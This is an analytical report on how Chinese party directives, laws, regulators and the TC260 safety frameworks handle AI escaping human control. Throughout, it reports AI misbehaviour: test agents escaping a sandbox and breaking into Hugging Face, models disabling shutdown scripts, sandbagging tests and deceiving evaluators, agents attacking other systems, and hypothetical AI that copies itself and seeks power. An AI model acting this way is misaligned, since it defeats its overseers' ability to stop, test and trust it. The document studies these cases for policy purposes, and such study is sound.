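# How China Is Preparing for Advanced AI Escaping Human Control

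## Chinese AI policy bodies and the legal force of their documents

On 13 September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published a signed article about artificial intelligence (AI) in a government magazine. His ministry, the MSS, is China's civilian intelligence and counter-intelligence service. Most of the six dangers he listed came from abroad, and he named two American models as a threat to Chinese infrastructure. A day later TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, released the third edition of its AI Safety Governance Framework, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Framework 3.0 is guidance for people who build, deploy and use AI, and it covers models that refuse to shut down and AI that might escape human control.

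Chen wrote mainly about what enemies could do with AI. World Journal's *中國國安部長警告：AI恐成為外國勢力 威脅共產黨統治*, which draws on New York Times reporting, remarks that he seemed to care more about foreign subversion of Communist Party rule than about runaway machines. TC260 wrote much more about what AI could do on its own, though its framework also has an entry on foreign states cutting off supplies of chips and software. Chinese policy therefore addresses both fears, sometimes in the same document. Assessing what China has prepared for, and by what means, first requires knowing what officials mean by "loss of control" and which of their documents are legally binding.

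### Three senses of "loss of control"

The Chinese term for loss of control is *shikong* (失控). In September 2026, the United Nations' scientific panel on AI gave a working definition of loss of control, which Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* words as humans being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. This threshold is low, since a failure lasting a few hours could meet it. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 sets a much higher threshold for *full* loss of control. Lianhe Zaobao's *AI会否失控毁灭人类？* summarises it as a system being beyond effective human control, with people finding it extremely hard or impossible to recover the situation.

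The difference between the two shows in how people interpret the incident of July 2026, when AI agents being tested at the American company OpenAI escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform. Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN panel, took it to show that the conditions for loss of control had come together in a real system. According to the commentary in Lianhe Zaobao, a system that carries out one intrusion is still far from one that can keep hold of resources and block human intervention. Both can be right because they apply different standards.

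Chinese official texts use the same word for this whole range of meanings. The mildest is that an agent, a system built on a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks of many steps, exceeds its instructions. Given a legitimate task, it acquires permissions or takes actions that nobody authorized. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) gives the example of an agent that breaks the rules while pursuing a legitimate goal and attacks other computer systems on its own initiative. This sense does not imply that the agent would resist if its operator tried to shut it down.

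Models that resist correction or shutdown are a problem for any policy that relies on inspections and emergency stops. TC260 cites industry reports of models that were told to shut down but altered or disabled the shutdown script and carried on with the task. It also cites models that recognised a test, performed below their ability and concealed what they had done. With such models, an off switch may not work, and the test results a regulator relies on may be false.

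The third sense is AI that competes with humanity for power. China's first framework, from September 2024, already included this scenario. According to Reuters, the framework said it could not be ruled out that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, develop self-awareness and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. This remains a hypothesis about future systems, whereas researchers and companies have already reported the behaviour described by the first two senses.

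A system might move from the first of these to the last, but it need not, and they call for different remedies. Tight permissions and good logs would help a great deal with an office assistant that deletes the wrong files, but probably much less with a system that can copy itself beyond its operator's reach.

Misuse is a separate risk from loss of control. When a criminal directs a model to write malicious code and it complies, the model is under control, but the wrong person controls it. TC260 mentions both risks in one passage on cyberattacks, which covers an attacker who gives orders in ordinary language and an agent that forms the intention to attack by itself. But the word *shikong* ("loss of control") is sometimes applied to misuse too. The second framework, of 2025, warns of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical ...". *How China Views AI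 Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) rightly classes this as a risk of misuse, because the fear is that terrorists will learn something from an AI system that is itself still under control.

### One word for safety and security

A second ambiguity comes from translation, because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety", protection from accidents and malfunctions, and "security", protection from enemies. Chen's article and the framework both have 人工智能安全, literally "AI *anquan*", in their titles. Cowhig (2026), in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, translates the minister's phrase as a "Security Barrier for Artificial Intelligence", while TC260's own English title is "AI Safety Governance Framework". Each translation suits its text, but the different English words hide the fact that Chinese readers see both officials as writing about the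 same subject.

The ambiguity is useful to officials, who can call for stronger AI *anquan* without saying whether they are worried about a faulty agent or a foreign spy. The English translation is little help in identifying the source of the danger, so readers have to infer it from the surrounding text.

### Who makes AI policy

The party leadership under Xi Jinping sets the direction. Xi told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control", Reuters reported. The State Council, China's cabinet, turns this direction into work for the ministries. At its 16 October meeting, chaired by Premier Li Qiang, the ministers called for better risk assessment and for holding the bottom line of AI *anquan*, but Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国常会：加强风险研判评估 守牢AI安全底线* devotes far more space to their plans for spreading AI through the economy.

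The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which is both a party office and a state agency, is the country's main regulator of the internet, data and AI. It writes binding rules for online services and guides work on the frameworks. According to Sheehan and Singer, the main motive for China's binding AI rules so far has been to control politically sensitive content, while concerns about privacy, discrimination and jobs have been secondary.

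TC260 works under the CAC's guidance. It brings together officials, institutes and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei to draft technical standards, and issues the frameworks. The national computer emergency centre, CNCERT, also comes under the CAC and handles network incidents. It released Framework 2.0 jointly with TC260 and is now a lead drafter of a standard for agents.

Two economic ministries also shape AI policy. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology decides which devices may connect to China's telecommunications networks. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planner, has recently begun to call publicly for AI legislation. In May 2026, both joined the CAC in issuing a policy on AI agents, which Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* describes.

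The MSS investigates espionage and subversion and has enforcement powers in that field. Other bodies make the rules for AI developers, so its minister has to press them for changes. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险* reports that Chen used his article to ask for a supervision platform for AI and regular risk guides for companies and government departments. The foreign ministry speaks for China abroad. PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) reports that on 15 September the ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called for safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control". He was addressing other governments, and his ministry does not regulate Chinese AI companies.

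### Which documents bind

These bodies publish many kinds of documents, and news reports often call all of them "rules". The list below ranks them by legal force, from strongest to weakest.

| Document | Who must obey | What follows if they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Law, passed by the national legislature | Everyone within its scope | Fines, closure or loss of licence; prosecution if the act is a crime |
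| Departmental rule, from a ministry or the CAC | Companies and people in the field | Warnings, orders to correct, capped fines; heavier penalties where a law provides them |
| Mandatory national standard | Whoever makes, sells or provides the product or service | A ban on selling or providing it, and penalties under related laws |
| Recommended standard | Nobody, unless a rule, a contract or the company's own declaration adopts it | Liability under that rule, contract or declaration |
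| Policy opinion | Lower-ranking officials; companies only through other rules | Pressure from superiors; no penalty for companies from the opinion itself |
| Guidance framework | Nobody | Nothing directly |
| Leader's speech | Nobody in law; officials and party members in practice | Political and career consequences |
| Signed article | Nobody | Nothing |

As of early November 2026, China had no national law specifically on AI, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). General laws apply, including the criminal code and the laws on data and personal information, and the legislature has added a clause on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. In May the State Council put a comprehensive AI law in its legislative plan. The legislature committed to less in its own plan, which left the drafting to "the relevant parties" and promised deliberation as circumstances allow, according to Legal Daily's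 *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026). On 3 November Wang Ruomeng of the NDRC said that the work would speed up. He also promised companies transition periods and room to experiment, as Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI* reports.

Most of the binding AI-specific law is therefore one level down, in departmental rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI. Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told Legal Daily that the requirements on algorithm filing, transparency and safety assessment should eventually move into higher-level law to give them more authority. Companies already take the rules seriously. In 2023, according to Outlook India, Chinese developers held back their chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules on generative AI, then released several major products once the rules were in force.

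The first mandatory standard for AI agents is still in preparation and will not be binding until it takes effect. The state standards administration formally opened the project in July 2026 under the plan number 20263116-Q-252, in which the Q marks a mandatory standard. The reporter 宜欣 (2026) writes in *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* that the finished standard is meant to give regulators a statutory basis for supervision, testing and market access.

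Policy opinions work indirectly. *國家數據局擬完善數據規則，賦能AI創新發展* (etnet, 2026) describes an example, a draft that the National Data Administration released for comment in November 2026. Under the draft, an AI company could cite its compliance with the law and its reasonable precautions as grounds for reduced liability. A company that took no precautions and caused harm would be held responsible "according to law", meaning under existing statutes. The draft creates no new offence, but it gives companies and officials a picture of what a careful company does. The May policy on agents has about the same legal force. Reuters calls it guidelines but also writes that it "requires" developers to improve their control over agents, which is a stronger word than such a document can support by itself.

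A document's rank alone can be a misleading guide to its force, because even a low-ranking document can be enforced if its issuer controls a licence. On 6 November 2026 the industry ministry issued a notice, a low-ranking type of document, on phones, tablets and wearables with built-in agents. According to ITHome's *工信部加强智能体终端设备进网管理，规范终端与智能体适配*, manufacturers must have those agents checked for compatibility during the test that every such device undergoes before it may join the network. App stores must require corrections to unverified agents or remove them. The sanction comes from the existing licensing system.

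Framework 3.0 is not backed by any such licence. Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, agreed in CCTV News' *人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that it is not compulsory, but said regulators can use it as a standard for judging companies. It may also be an early version of later binding rules. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does, and there is some evidence for this. Four months after Framework 1.0, TC260 had a draft outline of the standards needed to implement it. Ten days after Framework 2.0, it was recruiting drafters for a standard on grading risks. But the finished standards that Sheehan and Singer could cite by October 2025 covered the labelling of AI-generated content, not loss of control.

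At the bottom of the table, legal force is a poor guide to political weight. Xi's Shanghai speech created no duty that a court could enforce. People's Daily's *以系统思维筑牢智能时代网络安全人民防线* (2026) quotes a series of questions he asked there about living with thinking machines and keeping algorithms safe. Two months after the speech, TC260 listed seeking answers to four "questions of the times" as a purpose of Framework 3.0, and officials who draft standards know that those questions are Xi's. A minister's signed article carries less political weight than Xi's speech. The long extract in 金融界's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) includes Chen's complaint that existing law often lags behind AI, but he depends on the bodies that write laws and rules to change that.

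## Human control in party directives and Chinese law

Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, the first time he had attended it in person. He made four points, on openness, security, respect for different civilisations and global governance. Under security, he called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "ensure that AI is always under human control" (Xi, 2026, *Full text*, English version on the national legislature's website).

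He also asked governments to take seriously the "inherent and secondary risks" of AI. In Chinese, "inherent" is *neisheng* (内生), meaning that the risks arise inside the technology, and "secondary" is *yansheng* (衍生), meaning that they follow from it. TC260 uses *yansheng* for its class of derivative risks. Chinese officials would notice this link at once, but the official English translation obscures it. Xi did not name the TC260 class that falls between these two, risks from the use of AI, but his next sentence warns against abuse and malicious use.

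The word *shikong* (loss of control) appears near the end of the speech. In the bilingual text that Yunnan province's foreign affairs office published, Xi argues that the faster AI advances, the more promptly people must improve their measures against loss of control. He gives no example of loss of control and does not describe a model that resists its operators.

Early in the speech Xi also asked the four "questions of the times" (时代之问) that Framework 3.0 cites. When machines begin to think, how should people live with them? When algorithms take part in decisions, how can *anquan* be guaranteed? When technology challenges ethics, how can governance keep up? And when the divide keeps widening, how can everyone benefit? Only the first two have much to do with control, and the fourth is mostly about poorer countries' access to AI. Five days later, in an interview with People's Daily (2026),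 the scholar Zhu Konglin called the first question the fundamental one. He drew a red line from it, that AI must always serve people and never dominate them. But the dangers he described were mostly social, such as the fear of being replaced and confusion over who is responsible when a machine decides.

Officials soon reused Xi's wording. The heading of his second point was "strengthen risk awareness, ensure security and controllability", and the Cyberspace Administration of China used the same words as a guiding principle of Framework 3.0 when it announced the document in September. A day later, Guo Jiakun of the foreign ministry called for safeguards in words that, as PTI quotes them, follow Xi's sentence on loss of control almost clause by clause. A leader's speech works as an instruction in China by supplying phrases that lower officials must then give specific content.

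### What Xi may have meant by control

In the *Forum* of DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies says the speech contains Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. He had warned of loss of control at a January 2026 study session of the Politburo, the party's top policy body, but he was discussing future technologies in general.

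Arcesati is cautious about what this shows. "Controllable" has appeared in Chinese AI policy for years, and it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She thinks *shikong* probably does refer to AI systems that misbehave, and she takes the phrase "inherent risks" as a hint that Xi may worry about flaws in the design of models. But she finds it unclear whether China's leaders share foreign safety researchers' concern that a capable system might pursue its own goals. An essay in the party's main theoretical journal, published the day before the speech, pointed to a broader idea of human control that includes preserving human judgment and power as AI spreads.

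Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group gives more weight to the passage's placement. Leaders used to leave AI safety to the end of their remarks or list it among other topics. In July, Xi gave it substantial attention twice within days, in Shanghai and at a national science conference. Lu attributes the change to Chinese models having come close to the frontier, so a danger that once seemed distant and foreign now concerns China's own companies. She leaves open whether the shift is strategic or merely opportunistic, and notes that China still imposes only modest requirements on foundation models, the general-purpose models that other products are built on.

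The setting of the speech supports some of this caution. Xi was addressing foreign governments, and right after the line on human control he asked them to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a complaint China usually makes about American export controls. He might have used much the same words if he had wanted only to reassure other countries. The earlier party documents are useful evidence because Xi's colleagues wrote them mainly for officials at home.

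### Earlier directives

Chinese official language about controlling AI predates the current alarm. The State Council's 2017 AI development plan set the aim of keeping AI "safe, reliable and controllable", and Xi repeated those three words at a Politburo study session on AI in October 2018. The exact phrase he used in Shanghai, 确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下 ("ensure that AI always remains under human control"), appears in a set of ethical norms that an expert committee under the science ministry issued in September 2021. Under those norms, people should have the right to leave an interaction with an AI system and to halt its operation at any time. The phrase reappeared as a task for AI developers in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced to foreign leaders in Beijing in October 2023.

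Party leader Xi used the wording in a major speech about five years after an advisory committee did, but with less detail. The committee's experts had written in 2021 of a right to stop the machine, while Xi stated the goal without saying how to achieve it.

The party put AI safety on its domestic reform agenda in July 2024. The Central Committee, which has about 200 full members and meets in a plenum roughly once a year, adopted a long resolution on reform that included an instruction to establish a system for supervising AI safety. The instruction takes up half a sentence and appears alongside disaster relief, workplace accidents, food and drug safety and biosecurity, which suggests that the drafters had accidents and public hazards in mind. In a separate part of the resolution, on managing online opinion, the Central Committee called for better mechanisms to develop and manage generative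 AI. The ministries were much further along with this second instruction, which reflects a worry about speech rather than harm.

In February 2025 the party and the State Council issued a new version of the national emergency response plan, which names AI safety among the risks that the authorities should guard against. This is perhaps the clearest sign before 2026 that the leadership regarded AI as a possible source of emergencies. The plan sorts emergencies into natural disasters, accidents, public health events and threats to social order, with no separate class for AI, and leaves the procedures for particular dangers to special plans. Cybersecurity incidents have had such a plan since 2017, but none seems to have been published for AI. Officials facing a model that was copying itself between data centres would therefore probably have to use the procedures for a cyberattack.

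Two months later, on 25 April 2025, the Politburo held another study session on AI. Xi told its members that AI brought unprecedented risks, and asked for laws, policies, application norms and ethical rules, together with systems for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He gave an almost identical list in Shanghai in July 2026, but added that the purpose of these measures was to keep AI under human control and prevent loss of control. He was still asking for the same measures, which suggests that many of them did not yet exist.

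The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 continues this programme. In its proposals for the plan, adopted by the Central Committee in October 2025, the party repeated the April list of laws, policies, norms and ethical rules for AI governance, but gave far more space to spreading AI through industry and public services. The chapter on national security lists AI with cyberspace, data, biology, nuclear technology, space and the deep sea as new fields where China must build up its security capacity. The proposals leave unclear whether that capacity is meant for accidents or for enemies, though its place in a national security chapter suggests enemies first. The NDRC has since made clear that the plan does not favour restriction. Its official Wang Ruomeng told reporters in November 2026 that China would keep encouraging open AI development through 2030, according to Báo Mới.

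### The 2023 measures on generative AI

The most important binding rules specific to AI are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the CAC and six other bodies put into force on 15 August 2023. They cover services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. Providers must exclude illegal content, such as calls to subvert the state, and uphold "core socialist values". They must also take steps against discrimination, use lawful training data and respect privacy and intellectual property.

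A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must also carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the CAC. In practice this covers nearly every sizeable chatbot. The technical standard that companies follow for the assessment lists 31 risks in five groups: violations of socialist values, discrimination, commercial misconduct, infringement of other people's rights, and inaccuracy in fields that need reliable answers. Testers question the model, check its answers and measure how often it refuses questions it should refuse. The assessment does not require them to test whether a model would disable its own shutdown script if it had access to one, so a model that would do this could still pass.

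Under the Measures, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and spreading it, retrain or adjust the model, and report to the authorities. These duties require the provider to intervene in the model's behaviour, but only in response to illegal content. They would not apply if an agent deleted a customer's database without permission, because the agent would have produced no illegal content. The provider would have failed in its separate duty to offer a safe and stable service, but the Measures state that duty in one general sentence and give no test for whether a provider has met it.

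A larger gap is that the Measures do not apply to organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents escaped during a test, before any release. The Measures would not cover a similar escape from a Chinese laboratory. The most capable models spend months inside companies before release, and a model that can escape its sandbox, the isolated environment in which developers test it, may do so during that time.

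Newer drafts still describe the risk in a similar way. The National Data Administration's proposal of November 2026 asks AI companies to set up risk controls on their models' output. According to etnet, these controls are meant to stop content that endangers national security, breaches privacy or copyright, or goes against mainstream values. The companies would also need an emergency procedure, again for this kind of output.

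### Cybersecurity Law and incident reports

The Cybersecurity Law is the first national law in this field to mention AI by name. The legislature added Article 20 in October 2025, and the revised law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Global Times' *China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude economy* (2026). Under this article, the state supports research into AI theory and algorithms, builds up training data and computing power, improves ethical norms, and strengthens risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision. A second paragraph encourages using AI to defend networks.

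The legal scholar Zhi Zhenfeng told Legal Daily that the new provision gives AI's trustworthiness, reliability and controllability a solid basis in law. This is true in that the CAC or a ministry can now cite an act of the legislature when it writes rules on AI risk. But the state is the subject of every sentence on AI in the article, which imposes no duty on any company, and the law attaches no penalty to it. The article's reference to "risk monitoring" covers a model that acts against its operator, though no one has to do anything about such a model until further rules exist.

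The older parts of the law may matter more, because they cover damage to networks whatever the cause. Network operators, which include almost any organisation running an online system, must protect their systems, keep an emergency plan and act when an incident occurs. The 2025 amendment also raised the fines, so an operator whose neglect causes critical information infrastructure, such as a power or payment network, to lose its main functions now faces a fine of up to 10 million yuan. An AI agent that got into such a network could trigger these penalties, though they would fall first on the organisation that failed to keep it out.

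Since November 2025, the CAC's measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents have required operators of critical information infrastructure to report a serious incident within one hour. Most other operators have four hours to inform the provincial cyberspace office, and all must submit a full account within 30 days of dealing with the incident. The duty applies from the second-lowest of four severity grades upward. An incident reaches that grade if, for example, the personal data of a million people leak.

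The broad definition of an incident covers harm to networks, data or services from human causes, attacks, vulnerabilities, software or hardware defects, force majeure and "other factors". A break-in by an AI agent is arguably a software defect for its operator and an attack for its victim, so the definition very likely covers such a case even though the drafters did not have it in mind. A reporting duty like this would have applied to an intrusion on the scale of the one at Hugging Face, had it happened in China.

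But the duty to report would have fallen first on the victim, because it applies to the operator of the network that suffers harm. A company whose agents broke in would have to report only if its own systems were also damaged. This is odd because the company running the agents has the logs, the model and the only reliable way to stop it. The duty also doesn't cover near misses. If a model lied about its abilities in a test, or copied its own files to another server before engineers caught it, there would be no damage to report. In other fields, especially aviation, investigators learn a great deal from accidents that almost happened, and for loss of control those early signs may be the most valuable information a regulator could get.

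### What the courts have added

China's courts have recently addressed autonomous systems more directly than its regulators have, although only for disputes about compensation. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued its first general guidance on cases involving AI, which Greenberg Traurig's *China Newsletter* (2026) summarises. Liability still normally depends on fault, so a person who suffers harm has to show that someone was careless, unless a particular law provides otherwise. When deciding fault, judges should consider how autonomous and transparent the system was, how large the risk was, what preventive measures were technically feasible, and whether the user could foresee and control the harm.

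This applies to a model that acts against its operator's wishes. A small firm that deployed an agent as instructed and could not have predicted its behaviour would have a good defence. A developer that knew of the tendency and left out an available safeguard would have a weaker one. The law firm points out that documented precautions help a company in court. This gives developers a financial reason to keep logs and install stop mechanisms even where no regulator requires them.

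The guidance is neither a law nor a formal judicial interpretation, so courts do not have to apply it. Fault may also be hard to prove when the developer holds all the evidence about the model. And a court can act only after harm has occurred and someone has sued. This is a sensible way to divide the cost of a deleted database, but it offers very little protection in the most extreme scenario, where there might be no one left who could sue.

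### The slow progress of a general AI law

A comprehensive law could close several of these gaps. In August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official for AI affairs, told a United Nations meeting that China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). In Chinese legislative planning, "research" commits no one to producing a draft, and officials alternated between that word and stronger ones all year.

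In early March the standing committee of the National People's Congress, the body that passes most Chinese laws, promised to strengthen its legislative research on AI, etnet reported. Days later the justice minister, He Rong, promised to accelerate such research, according to Xinhua's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026). By May the State Council was writing about speeding up the legislation itself. On 31 July the NDRC's spokesman, Jiang Yi, made the strongest statement, which ITHome reported under a headline about accelerating the "Artificial Intelligence Law". Sun's statement a few weeks later was about research again.

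The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 both listed a draft AI law for submission to the standing committee, but no draft arrived, which is a reason to doubt current promises. The 2025 plan replaced the draft law with a vaguer reference to legislation for the "healthy development" of AI, a phrase still in use. Zhi told Legal Daily that the standing committee's own plan for 2026 lists AI legislation among its preparatory projects. That status is weaker than a scheduled first reading.

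The committee's meetings since then fit that status. In late August its members considered bills on medical insurance, farmland, road traffic and many other subjects, but the agenda in Yicai's *十四届全国人大常委会第二十四次会议在京举行* (2026) includes no bill on AI. At the next session, which ended on 6 November, they considered ten draft laws and passed five. The laws named in Báo Mới's *Ủy ban Thường vụ Nhân đại Toàn quốc Trung Quốc thông qua* cover subjects such as Antarctica, water and cross-border corruption. The committee did approve one text on AI, the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization, a new international body in Shanghai.

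The government's latest substantial statement came from Wang Ruomeng on 3 November, three days before that session closed. According to Caixin, he described a "foundational, comprehensive" AI law and, on a separate track, legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI. In early December, Greenberg Traurig reported that China still had no dedicated national AI law. Important bills usually go through three readings, and the standing committee normally meets every two months, so an AI law seems unlikely to take effect before late 2027 unless the leadership decides to hurry.

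It is also uncertain how much such a law would address loss of control. Zhi wants legal work over the next three to five years to focus on data flows, algorithm filing and safety assessment, the division of liability, and China's role in global governance. He puts data first because he considers the lack of data rules the industry's biggest obstacle. In the same interview, Dai Xin of Peking University says he wants a law that settles who decides what and by which procedure. That could include who has the authority to order a model switched off, though he does not mention it.

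Wang promised safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, from development to operation, which would cover the testing period that the 2023 measures leave out. Báo Mới's report describes these standards as a defence against loss of control, but the remarks it attributes to Wang do not use the term. He also said that developers and operators must disclose safety hazards, incidents and vulnerabilities. If a draft keeps the word "hazards" and adds a deadline and a penalty, a company would have to report a model that had tampered with its shutdown script, even if the model had not yet damaged anyone's network.

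## How three official frameworks describe loss of control

A duty to report safety hazards, like the one Wang Ruomeng promised, would need an official account of what counts as a hazard. China's closest equivalent for loss of control is a few pages in TC260's three AI Safety Governance Frameworks. The frameworks are not binding, but TC260 has issued a new edition each September, and the changes are a good guide to how official thinking has moved. In 2024 the committee described a future in which AI might compete with humanity for control, and by 2026 it was also describing what models had already done in tests.

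### Who drafted the frameworks

TC260 releases each edition during China's annual Cybersecurity Week, starting with Framework 1.0 on 9 September 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the committee consulted people across the AI community so that the industry would accept that edition. A year later CNCERT, the national computer emergency centre, organised the work on Framework 2.0. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) names two of the participants in Framework 3.0, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own Data and Technology Support Centre. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을...* (2026), a South Korean commentary, puts the total at 26 institutes, universities and companies.

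Both bodies the CAC names belong to it, so the regulator's own experts probably contributed heavily to the latest text. Geopolitechs wrote in 2025 that the CAC had become cautious about new binding rules and was using these yearly updates to keep its influence over AI. If so, the frameworks reflect the regulator's thinking more closely than their lack of legal force suggests.

Sheehan and Singer conclude that Framework 2.0 was mainly for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers, which matters because a text for foreigners might be mostly diplomacy. They point out that TC260 released it at a domestic event, even though the United Nations General Assembly was only a week away. Still, each edition has an official English version, and TC260 presented the first as a way to carry out Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative.

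The English half of Framework 3.0 translates the Chinese word *yansheng* in two ways. Risks that spread from AI into society are "secondary" in the heading for the risks but "derivative" in the heading for the remedies. An English reader could easily take these for two classes of risk.

The main passages on loss of control compare as follows.

| Edition and place | What TC260 describes | Class of risk | Future or present |
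|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, clause 3.2.4(c) | AI acquires resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and tries to take control from humans | Application (under "ethical risks") | Future |
| 2.0, section on derivative risks | The same steps, after a sudden leap in intelligence | Derivative | Future |
| 3.0, introduction to the risk chapter | AI might even escape human control | Derivative | Future |
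| 3.0, clause 2.1.1(d) and Box 1 | Models take permissions, deceive evaluators, hide abilities and refuse instructions | Inherent | A possibility for models in general; reported cases in a few |
| 3.0, clause 2.2.3(c) and Box 2 | Agents attack other systems in order to complete a legitimate task | Application | A possibility in use; repeated cases in research and tests |

### Framework 1.0: the last of the ethical risks

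The risk chapter of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) ends with an entry called "Risks of AI becoming uncontrollable in the future". It describes a self-aware AI that competes with humans for control. The committee's English version uses the phrase "there is a risk", but the Chinese is more hesitant and closer to Reuters' wording, "could not be ruled out".

Framework 1.0 has only two classes of risk, inherent and application. TC260 put loss of control in the application class, under "ethical risks", after discrimination and the disruption of traditional views on work and family. The placement is odd because application risks arise when people use AI badly or for bad ends, and an AI seizing control is hardly a use of AI by people. TC260 may have had no better place for it. The only remedy for ethical risks that would help against such a system was a call for emergency controls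 on AI in government, critical infrastructure and other key sectors.

The same edition also uses "loss of control" in a more ordinary sense. In a clause on finance, energy, telecommunications and transport, TC260 warns that improper use or an outside attack may cause systems to slow down, stop or go out of control. The 2024 edition therefore covers both a power grid that fails because someone has misused or attacked its software and a machine that seeks to rule. It has no entry for a model that lies to the engineers testing it or ignores an order to stop, although many safety researchers were studying these problems at the time.

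The weak point of the 2024 scenario is its reliance on self-awareness. No engineer knows how to test for that, so a reader who doubts that machines will become conscious can easily dismiss the whole entry. Most researchers who worry about AI seeking power do not think it would have to be conscious. They argue that money, computing power and freedom from interruption help with almost any goal, so a capable system might seek them either way.

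### Framework 2.0: a sudden leap and a new principle

In 2025 TC260 kept the same steps in Framework 2.0 but changed what would set them off. Framework 1.0 had attributed them to the "fast development" of AI. In Framework 2.0, as translated in Jiang (2025), *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, AI may make sudden, unexpected "leaps" in intelligence and then take steps such as acquiring resources and copying itself. The passage still opens with "In the future, it cannot be excluded".

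The change matters for planning because if the danger comes with steady progress, regulators can monitor that progress and tighten the rules along the way. An unexpected leap might leave them no time to react, so they would need safeguards in place beforehand. The preface to Framework 2.0 suggests a reason for the change. It describes the previous year's breakthroughs as "beyond expectation" and cites reasoning models and small, efficient models that anyone could download.

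TC260 also moved the scenario into a new class of derivative risks, together with worries about jobs, electricity and water, and people's emotional dependence on chatbots. Some of the risks in this class were relabelled from Framework 1.0. Jiang presents the class as new and quotes its passage on changing views of employment, childbirth and education, but Framework 1.0 lists almost the same sentence as an ethical risk. (Geopolitechs credits Framework 1.0 with three classes, including derivative risks, but the text has only two.) The new class still suits the scenario better, because it no longer implies that a user has misapplied AI.

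In a larger change, TC260 added a fifth principle, "trustworthy application, preventing loss of control", and an appendix on trustworthy AI to support it. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology who specialises in cybersecurity, wrote in a commentary that the principle was meant to keep AI's evolution safe, reliable and controllable, and to guard against runaway risks that could threaten human survival and development. In an explainer that Sheehan and Singer quote, Hong called the attention to extreme risks one of the most important updates. He wrote that it had brought existential risks into policy considerations, and gave two examples: the use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction, and AI that evolves uncontrollable behaviour.

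Hong somewhat overstates the novelty, since both of his examples are in Framework 1.0. In 2025, TC260 promoted loss of control from the last entry in a long list to one of five principles. This change matters in a Chinese policy document because officials who draft standards can cite a principle more easily than an entry under ethics.

Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, went further in a commentary published on the CAC's website. He argued that the core objective had changed from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control, which he called a "major leap" in the logic of governance. He also noted that the section on derivative risks covered social structures, scientific activity and humanity's long-term survival, whereas earlier discussion had mostly concerned harmful content and "cognitive confrontation", roughly the use of information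 to influence a rival's population.

That last observation is fair, but there are good reasons to doubt the "major leap". Loss of control is only one of nearly thirty risks in Framework 2.0. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, found that TC260 had kept the overall structure of Framework 1.0 and added detail, mainly by refining the classification of risks and introducing principles for grading them. Sheehan and Singer expect politically sensitive content to remain the regulators' first concern. They also warn that commentaries like Hong's are an imperfect guide to how officials will apply the text. Still, the CAC published on its website an interpretation that put human control first, so it was presumably content for companies to read the framework that way.

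From the start, the frameworks have covered weapons knowledge, which Hong set beside uncontrollable AI. In Framework 1.0, TC260 warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill a non-expert needs to design, make, obtain and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. It classed this as misuse of dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. In Framework 2.0, it explained that developers train models on very broad collections of text, which can include basic knowledge about such weapons, and that some systems can also look up documents while they answer. Extremists or terrorists could use these abilities to learn what they need, which would weaken existing arms control regimes. Sheehan and Singer call this perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that training a modern model gives it dual-use knowledge. Because this is a risk of misuse, making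 models more obedient would not reduce it.

### Framework 3.0: self-acceleration in the preface

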